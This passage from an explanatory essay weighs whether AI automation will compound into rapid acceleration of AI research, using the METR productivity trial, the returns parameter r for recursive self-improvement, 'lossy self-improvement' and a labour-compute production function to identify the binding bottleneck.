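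Success on separate tasks also doesn't translate directly into faster research. If writing code takes 30% of the time on a project and agents reduce that to nothing, the project still takes 70% as long, so it is about 1.4 times as fast. The share of code that AI writes, more than 80% at Anthropic by May, is therefore a poor measure of how much faster research has become. Anthropic has said that choosing research directions remains the bottleneck. If that takes a tenth of the total time, research could be at most ten times as fast, even if everything else were instantaneous.

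People's own impressions of the speed-up can be badly wrong. In 2025, the evaluation group METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with or without AI tools. They took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Models have improved a lot since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the gap between impression and measurement is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask researchers how much faster they have become.

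### Do the gains compound?

People who expect rapid acceleration argue that each improvement in AI makes the next one quicker to find. Aaronson wrote in November 2026 that many of the smartest people he knew expected recursive self-improvement within 12 to 18 months. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave a careful version of the argument in 2025, centred on r, the number of times AI software doubles in quality when the total research effort behind it doubles.

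Suppose AI does all the research, and its speed is proportional to the quality of its software. Each doubling of quality then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 79% as long as the last, and progress accelerates until something else stops it. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, even though AI does all the work. Good ideas become harder to find in every case, and the outcome depends on whether research speeds up fast enough to compensate. Eth and Davidson concluded from past improvements in software that r could well be above 1. But those improvements came from a period in which experimental compute grew as well, so it is hard to know how much of the progress was due to research effort alone.

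Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, calls the process "lossy self-improvement". He argues that AI helps to build better AI, but friction absorbs part of the gain in each round, so improvement doesn't turn into a rapid takeoff. For example, if each round makes research 20% faster than the round before, ten rounds make it about six times as fast. But if the first round adds 20% and each later round adds half as much as the one before, research never becomes more than about 46% faster. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how quickly AI's help with AI research diminishes.

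Another argument is that ideas are of little use without compute to test them. Economists describe this with a production function, in which the rate of progress Y depends on research labour L, from people and AI together, and experimental compute K:

Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The number ρ determines how easily labour (L) and compute (K) can replace each other. Economists usually report it as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). The table shows how much faster research becomes if L and K both start at 1 and only L grows.

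| Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 16 |
| 2 | 4.3 | no limit |

An elasticity below 1 limits the speed, but the limit may be high. A small change in the elasticity changes the limit a lot, and the data don't determine the elasticity well. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated it in 2025 from data on four AI companies. Labour and compute replaced each other easily in one version of their model but hardly at all in another, which took into account that useful experiments grow along with the largest models. Both versions fit a small number of observations, so neither is strong evidence.

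Those who expect acceleration reply that automated researchers would also use compute better. They could choose more informative experiments, stop failing runs early and find algorithms that train equally good models with less compute. This would effectively increase K without new chips. The reply is partly right, but each of these savings is a discovery that someone has to test, and testing at full scale still takes a lot of compute.

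### Which limit is it?

Slow progress could have several causes, each needing a different remedy. Generalisation is the limit if a system can't produce or recognise the right idea even with ample compute and the freedom to act. Compute is the limit if there isn't enough of it to test good ideas. Organisations can also slow progress through approvals, security rules, scattered knowledge and the time people need to understand a result.

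The mathematical results show how difficult it can be to tell these cases apart. OpenAI's models left more than 90% of their problems unsolved. With more attempts they might solve many of the remainder, which would make compute the limit, but other problems might need a method the models would practically never sample. Measuring success rates at several compute budgets would help to separate the two cases, as would giving the model the central idea of a known proof, much like the test Qu suggests.

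The studies by Si and colleagues suggest that the AI ideas were limited more by poor judgement than by a lack of compute. More compute might have made a few of them work, but it would probably have helped the human ideas too. OpenAI's 25% success rate on code that serves models is more ambiguous. The code may be unlike anything in the training data, or the agents may lack access to documents and tests that the company's engineers use every day. Giving the same agents better access would show which explanation matters more.

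The time people need to understand new results may become a separate limit on automated AI research. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A company that requires its staff to understand a new training method before using it would face a similar delay, and it might have good safety reasons to accept one. The delay would come from the company's choice to require understanding, since an AI system could build on the result immediately.

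Anthropic's bottleneck, the choice of research directions, could belong to any of these groups. Models may be poor at judging unfamiliar directions, compute may be so scarce that people are reluctant to let agents commit it, or managers may not have handed over the decision yet. A company could test this by giving agents and experienced researchers equal compute budgets for projects of their own choice, and having one team carry out all the projects without knowing who chose them. If the agents' projects turned out as well as the researchers', the bottleneck would be organisational. If they did much worse, and larger budgets did not close the gap, poor generalisation would be the more likely cause.
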